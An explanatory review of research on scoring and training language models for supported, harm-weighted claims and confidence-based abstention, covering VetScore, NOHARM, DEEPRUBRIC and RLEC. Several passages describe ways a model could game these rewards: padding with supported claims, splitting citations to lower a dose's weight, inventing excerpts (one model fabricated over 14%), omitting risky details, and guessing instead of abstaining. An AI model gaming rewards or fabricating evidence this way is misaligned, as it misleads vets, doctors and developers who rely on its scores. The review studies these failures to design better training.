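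Suppose a model gives the dose of a drug for dogs and adds the years a study of the drug began and ended. The dose has a harm rating of 5 and each year has a rating of 1, so the total weight is 51.6.

| Which claim lacks support? | Share of claims supported | VetScore |
|---|---|---|
| The dose | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| One of the dates | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The low score for the unsupported dose depends partly on how the dates are rated. The model's instructions rate details such as a study's sample size as 1. The guide for human annotators rates sample size and study length as 2, because vets use them to judge how much to trust a finding. If both dates were rated 2, the score would be 0.18.

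Kartáč and colleagues also calculate an absolute score, which is the sum of the unsupported claims' weights. In the example it is 49.6, and it would not change if the model added more supported claims.

### How closely models match the experts

The researchers had six models answer 67 questions from the records of a veterinary question-answering service, then sampled 1,200 segments containing 4,986 claims. Six practising vets and twelve students or recent graduates rated the claims. Each claim had three raters, including at least one practising vet. The raters judged almost half of the claims to be unsupported.

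The service belongs to PrimVeterinary, and two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company. The company may benefit if customers see a good VetScore as a mark of quality, so a test by an outside group would be valuable.

Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, was 0.62 for support and 0.46 for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators had veterinary training and a detailed guide, but they often disagreed about how dangerous a claim was. Some consistently gave higher harm ratings than others, and the researchers adjusted for this before combining the ratings.

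The best models ranked claims in much the same order as the experts. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a rank correlation with the experts of 0.78 for support and 0.74 for harm, where 1 would mean an identical order. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, reached 0.72 on both. Without the detailed definitions of each harm level, Gemini 3.6 Flash's correlation for harm fell to 0.66.

It is less clear whether weighting by harm improves the final score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, including harm raised the correlation with the experts' absolute scores from 0.67 to 0.74. For the score from 0 to 1, the correlation was 0.76 with harm and 0.77 without. That score is divided by the total weight, which removes the difference between a segment full of doses and one full of background information, so it depends mostly on support.

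These correlations also can't show that the weights are right, because the researchers calculated the experts' scores by putting their ratings through the same formula. They never asked the experts how bad a whole segment was. A vet might think an unsupported dose is a hundred times worse than an unsupported date, or only ten times worse.

Models and experts also used the harm scale differently. Models rated claims 4 most often and seldom 5, while the experts mostly gave ratings between 2 and 4. Rating a claim about a dose 4 instead of 5 cuts the claim's weight by about two fifths.

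### Importance to the question

A claim can matter because it answers the user's question, whether or not an error would hurt anyone. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model label claims as vital, okay or less important to the question. Their main measures, called VITAL, count only the vital claims.

To test these measures, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and write two altered versions of each answer, one with the key information missing and one with it wrong. For questions with a single right answer, making the key information wrong lowered the share of all claims that trusted sources supported from 82.6% to 76.6%, and the share of vital claims they supported from 72.8% to 48.7%.

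A stricter measure flags an answer if even one vital claim lacks support. It flagged 89.5% of the answers with wrong key information, but also 45.0% of the unaltered ones, some of which may have contained errors.

The claims most important to an answer aren't always the ones that could do the most harm if wrong. If a vet asks which drug to try first, the name of the drug is vital and a dose mentioned in passing may not be, though a wrong dose could kill the animal. If a child asks how many planets there are, the number is vital, but a wrong number is harmless. Kartáč and colleagues wanted a measure of clinical importance that didn't depend on the question, and their harm-rating prompt leaves the question out.

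But without the question, VetScore has no information about who is asking. It weights every claim as if a vet will act on it, so a dose in a pub quiz about animals would get the same weight as a dose in a prescription.

Wanner and colleagues considered weighting every claim by its importance, but said it wasn't clear where the weights should come from. They suggested the weights would have to reflect users' preferences and might vary with the type of question.

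### Severity weights and missing advice

Human medicine has a benchmark that weights errors by harm. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based 100 cases on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each of the 4,249 actions on how appropriate it was and how much harm could follow from getting it wrong.

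NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. Suppose a good answer to a case should recommend four actions. Omitting one would have severe consequences, omitting another would have moderate consequences, and omitting either of the other two would have mild consequences. The weights total 34, so an answer that omits only the severe action covers three of the four actions but only 10/34 of the weight, or 29%. An answer that omits only one mild action covers 97%. A separate part of the score penalises inappropriate recommendations.

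Neither the ratio nor VetScore's exponent comes from data on injured patients. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest ones that kept the ranking of models stable when the weights changed slightly. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a hospital deciding which claims to check needs to know how much worse a severe error is. In the invented example of the quiz and the prescription, the losses differed by a factor of 10,000, far more than either scale allows.

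The largest difference between the two scores is that NOHARM counts missing advice. In the 2026 version, if a doctor had followed a system's advice without adding anything, it could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. VetScore examines only the claims in an answer, so an answer that omits an urgent referral could still get full marks.

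That 80% may overstate the danger somewhat. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also involved counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might reasonably assume someone else would handle. But doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, so leaving advice out is not a safe default.

Readers can also cause harm by rejecting correct advice. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 American doctors wrote plans for some of these cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better on average than those limited to conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them. VetScore's harm rating covers only what happens if a vet believes a wrong claim. Good support could also give a hesitant reader a reason to act on correct advice.

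### Likely errors and harmful errors

Another approach, which FACTOR takes, is to check more where the model is unsure. This directs effort towards claims that are likely to be wrong, whether or not the errors would hurt anyone.

Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of the year a drug went on sale and 97% sure of its dose. A method based only on uncertainty would check the year first. If a wrong year costs £1 and a wrong dose costs £10,000, the expected loss is 40p for the year and £300 for the dose. VetScore would put the dose first, but it would still do so if the model were practically certain of the dose and had a real chance of being wrong about a contraindication. Deciding when a check is worthwhile requires both the probability of an error and the harm it would do.

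An overall error rate can't supply the second number. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 open models and scored each error's severity from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, on questions that included many deliberate traps. But according to curves fitted to their scores, among the more serious errors, each extra point of severity made errors about 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B and only about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2.

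The exact figures warrant caution because several of Wang's preplanned checks failed, and merging the nine severity levels into five changed the ranking of the models almost completely. The study also defines severity as how wrong an answer is, from slightly imprecise to invented, not how much harm it could do. An invented detail about a pop song can therefore score 4, while a small dosing error that could injure someone might score 1.

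In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of information to choose which claims people would check. They were building a test set from AI-written research reports, which can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to verify. They therefore sampled 40 claims from each report, concentrating on those that were both consequential and likely to be wrong. PhD students with publications in the relevant field then checked the sampled claims.

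Choosing the right claims didn't make the checks reliable. The researchers had hidden claims with known answers among the rest, and the students judged only 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims were false or unsupported, so someone who rejected everything would have scored about 80%. After the students reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three successive AI checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Seeing the same claims several times may account for some of the improvement, but the result suggests the most dangerous claims need better support as well as more attention.

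### Where people and models want citations

Models may not put their citations where readers most want them. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (February 2026), Ando and Harada showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which should have a citation. They used sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged with a problem, such as vague wording, disputed facts or a medical claim without a source. After removing broken sentences, they had 2,596 pairs.

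People chose medical sentences most consistently. A medical sentence beat a vague one 75.9% of the time and beat each of the other types more than half the time. This fits the idea that people want support where mistakes could do harm, though they weren't asked about harm.

The researchers then gave the same pairs to 11 models. The best, from DeepSeek, matched the human choice 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models chose sentences with a "citation needed" tag more often than people did, with one exception at the smallest size. Ando and Harada suspect that the models learned this from Wikipedia text in their training data.

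All the models chose sentences containing numbers or people's names less often than people did, but by very different amounts.

| Who chose | Sentences with numbers | Sentences with names |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 70B | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Small | 48.0% | 43.9% |

The largest relative gaps were 22.6% for numbers, with Mistral Small, and 20.1% for names, with Llama 70B, or about 14 and 10 percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost matched people on numbers, and newer models have since replaced both, so the gap may no longer exist in leading products. Models in the test chose between two finished sentences, which may not predict where they put citations in their own answers.

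Ando and Harada next trained five open models on about 1,200 of the pairs, using a method that makes the human choice more likely. Agreement with people rose by an average of 5.76% relative to each model's starting point. Three models improved by 9% to 12%, and two became slightly worse. The smallest model improved most, but it started at chance, so it would still have agreed with people only about 56% of the time. The researchers give no separate results for numbers or names after training, so it's unclear whether training closed those gaps.

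The models may not be the only reason for the low agreement. Only one person judged each pair, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed. If people would often disagree, even a perfect model couldn't score much higher.

The presence of a number is also only a rough sign of how much harm a wrong claim could do. A study's sample size and a drug's dose are both numbers, but VetScore gives the dose far more weight. Training on human preferences would probably shift citations toward the more harmful errors, but a developer who wants citations to follow the stakes would do better to ask annotators which error could do more harm.

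### Rewarding the number and spacing of citations

*DEEPRUBRIC*, the method for training research agents, includes a reward for how many citations a report has and how evenly they are spread. Both belong to the formatting score, which makes up 40% of the citation reward:

format = quality × (0.7 + 0.1 × spacing + 0.2 × count).

Quality measures whether the citations point to passages the agent retrieved and are attached to meaningful stretches of text. The count score reaches its maximum at six different passages. The spacing score is highest when the citations span much of the report, fall at regular intervals and are centred on the middle.

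Spacing citations evenly makes little sense if the risks are concentrated in one place. A report on a drug might need three citations for the dose and its exceptions and none for three paragraphs of history. A model could raise its spacing score by moving some of those citations to the history.

Fortunately, the incentive is small. The citation reward makes up 20% of the total reward, and spacing and count together make up at most 2.4% of the total. Going from three passages to six adds at most 0.008 to a total that can't exceed 1. But training compares several reports on the same question, so a small difference could still matter when the reports are otherwise about equally good.

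The other 60% of the citation reward, which measures support, is an unweighted average over all claims, so an unsupported dose lowers the score as much as an unsupported date. A sentence with no citation gets full marks if the judge decides it doesn't need one, as with a transition or a summary. A report with one unsupported dose and nine such sentences could therefore score 0.9 for support.

### VetScore as a training reward

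Kartáč and colleagues present VetScore as a way to evaluate answers and to flag risky claims before a vet reads them. Each answer in their study had about 31 excerpts, more than a busy vet is likely to read. A product could use the harm ratings to show the excerpt for the dose first, or to warn the vet about any unsupported claim rated 4 or 5. Kartáč and colleagues don't test the score as a reward for training a model.

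Training a model with VetScore should be technically possible. *DEEPRUBRIC* already trains its agent with a weighted average of a judge's scores for the report on a list of criteria. VetScore is also a weighted average, with harm as the weight and support as the score. The best judges in Kartáč and colleagues' study typically wrote only 500 to 600 tokens per segment, so the scoring would take relatively little compute.

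Weighting by harm would make it harder for a model to raise its score by padding an answer with trivial supported claims. If a model adds nine such claims to an answer whose only claim is an unsupported dose, the unweighted share of supported claims rises from 0 to 0.9. VetScore rises only to 0.15, because each trivial claim has so little weight.

A model could still raise its score by adding serious claims. For example, it could accompany the unsupported dose with nine correctly quoted contraindications, each rated 5, and score 0.9. The vet would have more to read and still no evidence for the dose. The absolute score avoids this problem because extra supported claims don't reduce the penalty. But a model can get a perfect absolute score by making no claims.

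As with the aspirin advice, the easiest way to improve either version may be to leave out the detail that lacks support. That would be a mistake, because many of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. A developer could guard against this by listing in advance what a good answer must contain, weighting each item by the harm of leaving it out, and multiplying VetScore by the share of the total weight that the answer covers. Experts would have to write the list for each training question or check one written by a model.

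Fixing the weights before the model writes anything, as *DEEPRUBRIC* does, would also prevent the model from influencing them during training. VetScore derives its weights from the answer, so the model can influence them. For example, in Kartáč and colleagues' guide, the claim that a study's highest dose was 8 mg/kg is rated 1 by itself. It is rated 4 next to a claim that no dose caused side effects, because a vet would read the two together as a safe limit.

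VetScore rates claims one segment at a time, and each citation ends a segment. A model could therefore put a citation between the two statements, which might lower the dose claim's weight from 28.9 to 1 even though the vet would read almost the same text. Rating each claim in the context of the whole answer would probably prevent this but would take more compute.

The model could also invent its evidence, because VetScore checks claims against the model's excerpts without confirming that those excerpts appear in the source. One of the six models that wrote answers for the study, Mistral Small 4, fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts in whole or in part, according to an automatic check. Matching excerpts against the source, or preventing misquotes as GopherCite did, would remove most of the opportunity to invent evidence. But VetScore would still not measure whether a claim is true, unlike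 the penalties for wrong answers that some developers use.

Finally, training with a lenient judge would reward unsupported claims. The experts judged almost half of the claims unsupported, while some of the weaker open models flagged only about 20%. A model trained with one of those judges would get full credit for many claims that a vet would reject, including some doses. Because a single claim rated 5 can account for most of the score, one lenient verdict on a dose could outweigh accurate verdicts on everything else in the segment. A developer could reserve the strongest judge, or a human expert, for the few claims with the highest harm ratings.

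## Confidence targets: training a model to answer only when it is sure enough

VetScore lowers a model's score for a dangerous claim that lacks support. But an outdated leaflet can support a wrong dose, and a model that isn't sure of the dose may do better to say so. Most tests of language models discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore gets its best score by always guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

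The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this scoring even a random guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Such errors begin before post-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, the paper's theory predicts that a model trained only to predict text will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to abstain on those, but developers have little reason to teach it that if they judge the model by tests that reward guessing.

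### The rule behind a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state a confidence target and a matching penalty for errors. With a target of *p*, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*p*/(1 − *p*). If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

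Since 1 − *p* is positive, answering is better than abstaining only if *q* is greater than *p*. The table shows this calculation for a model that is 80% sure of its answer.

| Confidence target | Score for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | −3 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | Answer |
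| 0.9 | −9 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | Abstain |

(The paper gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

If a wrong answer costs a reader *L* and no answer costs them *H*, their confidence target is 1 − *H*/*L*. In the invented example, a wrong prescription costs £10,000 and holding off costs £1,000, so the doctor's target is 90%. If a wrong quiz answer costs £1 and a missing one costs 40p, the quiz-setter's target is 60%. A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer the quiz-setter but not the doctor.

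The rule applies to each answer separately. A model could be right 95% of the time and still give the doctor some answers it is only 50% sure of. So average accuracy above the target is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the model is following the rule.

### Telling a model the penalty

The simplest way to use a target is to put it in the prompt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this in *Honesty over Accuracy* with 11 leading models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the scoring rules in the prompts, "I don't know" earned 0 points and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

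Changing the penalty barely affected how often the models abstained. They almost never abstained on school maths problems. None abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions, although they got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. Some models did abstain more at higher penalties on graduate-level science questions, which were harder for them. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of these with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100.

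In one maths problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question left out how much one person's salary had risen. It reasoned that "I don't know" was the safest reply and drafted it, but then gave a wrong figure instead.

In other tests, models responded more strongly to the target, but not reliably. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises several of these tests. In a version of the Kalai paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 they would still have scored better by declining every question. In another study, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the target was only 10%.

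### Abstaining often without following the target

Moon's own test, from November 2026, shows why a high abstention rate can be misleading. The main part covered 12 versions of small open models from different stages of post-training. Moon stated the confidence target in the prompt and, in some runs, added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions.

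| Prompt | No target | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line made the models abstain on nearly every question, but raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher target, when they should have abstained more. Some models were also inconsistent, declining a question at one target but answering it at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model.

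The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate how likely their answers were to be right. To test this, Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to submit that answer. If the probability is 80%, a model should submit the answer at a target of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. The target still had little effect on the models' choices. Two larger models did better on this test, but the target hardly changed how often they abstained when they had to produce the answers themselves.

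The models in this test had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading systems, but they are a good reason to test any model at several targets. A hospital that tested a model only at a target of 0.9 and saw it abstain on 92% of questions could easily conclude that the model was being careful.

### Building the penalty into training

Mohamadi and colleagues next made the penalty part of the reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each with a different penalty, and tested them on 2,538 hard competition maths problems.

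| Penalty in training | Implied target | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. The last increase, from 5 to 10, lost far more right answers per error prevented, nearly eight. This is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does only five times as much.

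The models learned to abstain on problems they were likely to get wrong. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 withheld answers to 154 problems, and the unpenalised copy got only 34% of these right, compared with 88% overall. But the most cautious copy withheld answers to 878 problems, and the unpenalised copy got 75% of these right, so someone using the most cautious copy loses many answers that would have been correct.

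A weak model given a strict target answers almost no questions. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions. Without a penalty, it got about half of them right. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on more than 99%. That is probably the right behaviour for a model that knows so little medicine, but a clinic would need a better model.

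When one copy of the model abstains, the question can also go to another. The researchers tried giving each maths problem to the most cautious copy first and moving to the next most cautious if it abstained. When they stopped before the unpenalised copy, the system answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, and abstained on 4.6%, using only about 1.5 attempts per problem. A hospital could stop earlier and send the remaining questions to a pharmacist.

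### Why one model for every target first failed

Training a separate copy for each level of risk is awkward because one chatbot may serve both the quiz-setter and the doctor. Ideally, a single model would follow whatever target the prompt gave. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train such a model. They picked a random target for each question, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model learned to abstain more, but it abstained about equally often at every target, including 0, where it should always answer.

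Mohamadi and colleagues had little more success with a single model. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. Both teams suspected that constantly changing the penalty made the reward too noisy to learn from.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), He, He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO, the training method that Wu and colleagues had used. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

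The division can erase the target. Suppose the model writes eight replies to a question, four of them wrong answers and four abstentions.

| Target | Rewards (wrong, abstain) | After subtracting the average | After also dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1, 0 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0.9 | −9, 0 | −4.5, +4.5 | −1, +1 |

The strict target should penalize an error nine times as heavily, but the division gives the same result in both cases. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. Groups with only one kind teach the model nothing, because every reward equals the average. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the target, and these were rare and became rarer during training.

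### How RLEC restored the signal

He and colleagues dropped the division and kept the subtraction. A few strict targets could then dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. At a target of 0.99, it is 99 points.

They dealt with this by gradually shrinking the rewards at strict targets. At the start of training, a right answer at a target of 0.9 earned 1 and a wrong one lost 9. By the end, these were 0.1 and 0.9. Because both shrink by the same factor, answering still has a positive expected reward only when the model is more than 90% sure. The gradual change mattered because a model trained with the smaller rewards throughout failed to distinguish the targets. The researchers call the whole method RLEC, for Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets.

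A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way was tested on eight sets of questions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%. But a doctor who asked for 90% accuracy would still have got a wrong answer nearly one time in five, instead of at most one in ten.

The shortfall depends heavily on the subject. On school maths, accuracy was above the target at every setting. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy was below the target by an average of 38 percentage points. If every answer had been wrong, the average shortfall would have been 45 points. The model had trained on maths problems and on questions about paragraphs it was given, so it may not have learned to recognise gaps in its memory. Developers should test whether a target holds in the subject where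 they plan to use it, such as drug doses.

RLEC had little effect on the model's ability to answer. At a target of 0, it got 57.4% of all the questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with ordinary rewards. On competition maths problems, the model's behaviour kept changing smoothly as the target rose to 0.95, although the highest target in training was 0.90. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

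The lost signal doesn't explain every earlier failure. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model, using a version of GRPO that already left out the division, and it still responded weakly. The model may have needed more training. Its run lasted about 150 steps, while RLEC's lasted roughly 590, and RLEC began to treat a target of 0.9 differently only around the middle of its run.

It is also unclear how well such training works when the prompt is worded differently. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer at four confidence targets. The model learned to answer less often as the target rose, and answered only 5% of questions at a target of 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to 93%. RLEC may be less sensitive to wording, because it trains with a reward, while Moon trained the model to imitate examples. But He and colleagues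 tested RLEC with the same instruction they had used in training, and real users will phrase things in many other ways.

### Training a stated confidence instead

Another approach is to have the model always answer and give its confidence as a percentage. Software or the reader then compares that percentage with the target. The quiz-setter and the doctor could get the same answer, marked 80%, but only the quiz-setter would use it, because the doctor's target is higher.

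The reward has to make honesty the best policy. Wu and colleagues use

reward = 2*cy* − *c*²,

where *c* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right 80% of the time, stating 0.8 earns 0.64 on average. Claiming to be certain earns 0.60, and modestly stating 0.5 earns 0.55. A reward that is highest on average only when the model states its true chance of being right is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

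This reward is related to confidence targets. Suppose software used the model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain at every possible target *p*, and gave 1 − *p* for a right answer and −*p* for a wrong one. The average score would be exactly half this reward. The model therefore learns from all the targets at once, which avoids the noise of picking one at random.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this reward and tested it on 100 very hard maths problems. They measured how often a right answer got a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Training raised this rate from 72% to 90%. GPT-5 scored 71%, though it solved far more of the problems. So a small model can learn to judge its own answers better than a stronger model does.

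The skill only partly carried over to other subjects. On SimpleQA, the same measure rose from 56% to 70%, although the model had trained only on maths. The model had become better at ranking its answers, but its stated confidence was still about 46 percentage points away from its actual accuracy, so a reader who took "90% sure" literally would have been badly misled.

Developers can correct such errors by comparing a model's confidence with its results on labelled questions, but the correction may not carry over to other questions either. When Moon adjusted the models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied a target of 0.75 to another set, the models scored worse than if they had declined every question.

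It isn't clear which approach works better. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their most cautious model with one trained using RLCR, a similar method that teaches a model to state its confidence. The error rates were almost the same, but their model answered 62.9% of questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for the RLCR model. He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR using a score that counts both errors and lost answers. RLCR did better with a 4-billion-parameter model, and RLEC did better with a 30-billion-parameter one.

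The RLCR model's confidence scores in that study also came only in steps of 0.1. That is precise enough for a quiz, but not for a doctor who needs to distinguish 95% from 99%.

### Confidence in single steps

A reader can learn little from a single confidence figure about which part of a long answer to doubt. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 82%. A model with a target of 90% for the whole answer would have to decline, although each claim meets the target by itself. Giving the answer and marking the weakest claims would be more useful.

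Wu and colleagues trained a model to do something close to this for maths. The model states a confidence for each step of a solution and gives a reason. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so the researchers had to combine these confidences into one figure. Multiplying them worked poorly, because ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution, which may be about right but doesn't single out any step. Using the lowest confidence worked better, because the model then had to give at least one step 11% to reach the same figure.

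After this training, a correct step got a higher confidence than an incorrect one 79% of the time, up from 62%. GPT-5 judged which steps were correct, so the figures depend on its accuracy. A reader with ten minutes could use the confidence marks to decide which steps to check first. The marks show which steps are likely to be wrong, but not which would do the most harm if they were, so a product would also need harm ratings like VetScore's.

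### Measuring how often a model guesses

One way to measure guessing is to count how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. In the maths test by Mohamadi and colleagues, the unpenalised copy guessed on 99% of these questions and the most cautious copy on 7%.

In an invented example, two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One guesses on 60% of the other 400 and gives 240 wrong answers, so 71% of its answers are right. The other guesses on 5% and gives 20 wrong answers, so 97% of its answers are right. But real models differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, and a model could get a perfect guess rate of 0% by never answering. The guess rate is therefore only meaningful alongside the number of right answers.

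A low guessing rate also doesn't show that a model would follow a stated target. But if two chatbots differed as much as the models in the example, a doctor who switched between them would get a very different level of caution without asking for it.

### Who could set the target

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence target in each test question, even an arbitrary or random one, because everyone can then grade the answers in the same way. They considered basing penalties on the real harm an error would do, but rejected this as impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

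This is a good objection to building harm into a general test, because the test's designers can't know how people will use a model. It is much weaker once a model can follow any target, because developers can then leave the choice to someone who knows how the model will be used. A hospital could put a target in its chatbot's hidden instructions, and a law firm could choose a different one. Individual users could also set their own, but a patient asking about a drug interaction may not know how dangerous a wrong answer would be. If nobody set a target, the model would use a default chosen by the developer.

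The estimate of harm can be fairly rough. If the hospital thinks a wrong prescription costs between £5,000 and £20,000, and holding off costs £1,000, the target is between 80% and 95%. The uncertainty affects only answers the model is between 80% and 95% sure of. It should still give an answer it is 97% sure of and withhold one it is 60% sure of.

A hospital would still need different targets for different kinds of question, because a single target would treat a question about the pharmacy's opening hours like a question about a dose. A target also ignores the size of the error, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A dose that is 5% too high and one that is ten times too high both count as wrong.

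If the prompt doesn't state a target, the model has to infer the stakes from the question. None of these studies tests that ability directly, but the results on medical questions aren't encouraging. The subject alone should indicate that errors are serious, yet the 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested never abstained, including when the prompt didn't mention penalties. The models may have recognised the questions as exam questions, where a wrong answer hurts nobody. Moon's results suggest that abstention depends more on how the prompt offers that option. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, without stating a target, produced more abstention (55%) than the full rule with a target of 0.75 (20%).

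### How support changes the target

All of these methods affect whether a model answers or how sure it says it is. None of the rewards depends on whether the model supports its answer, so a model that gives the right dose of a medicine gets the same reward whether or not it quotes the leaflet. GopherCite's rule for abstaining did take its quotes into account, but the threshold was the same for every question in a given test.

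Support also affects what the target should be. The doctor's target of 90% assumes the doctor acts on the answer without checking it. Suppose the model attaches the line from the drug reference, and the doctor's quick check catches 80% of errors. A caught error leaves the doctor without an answer, which costs £1,000, while a missed one still costs £10,000. A wrong answer now costs £2,800 on average, so the target falls to about 64%, and the model that is 80% sure should answer the doctor.

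This works only if the check is good and the doctor makes it. If the check catches only half the errors, the target is about 82%, and the model should still decline. If the doctor doesn't check at all, the target is 90% again, however good the quotation is. Anyone who lowers a target because the model now quotes its sources should first find out how often readers open them.
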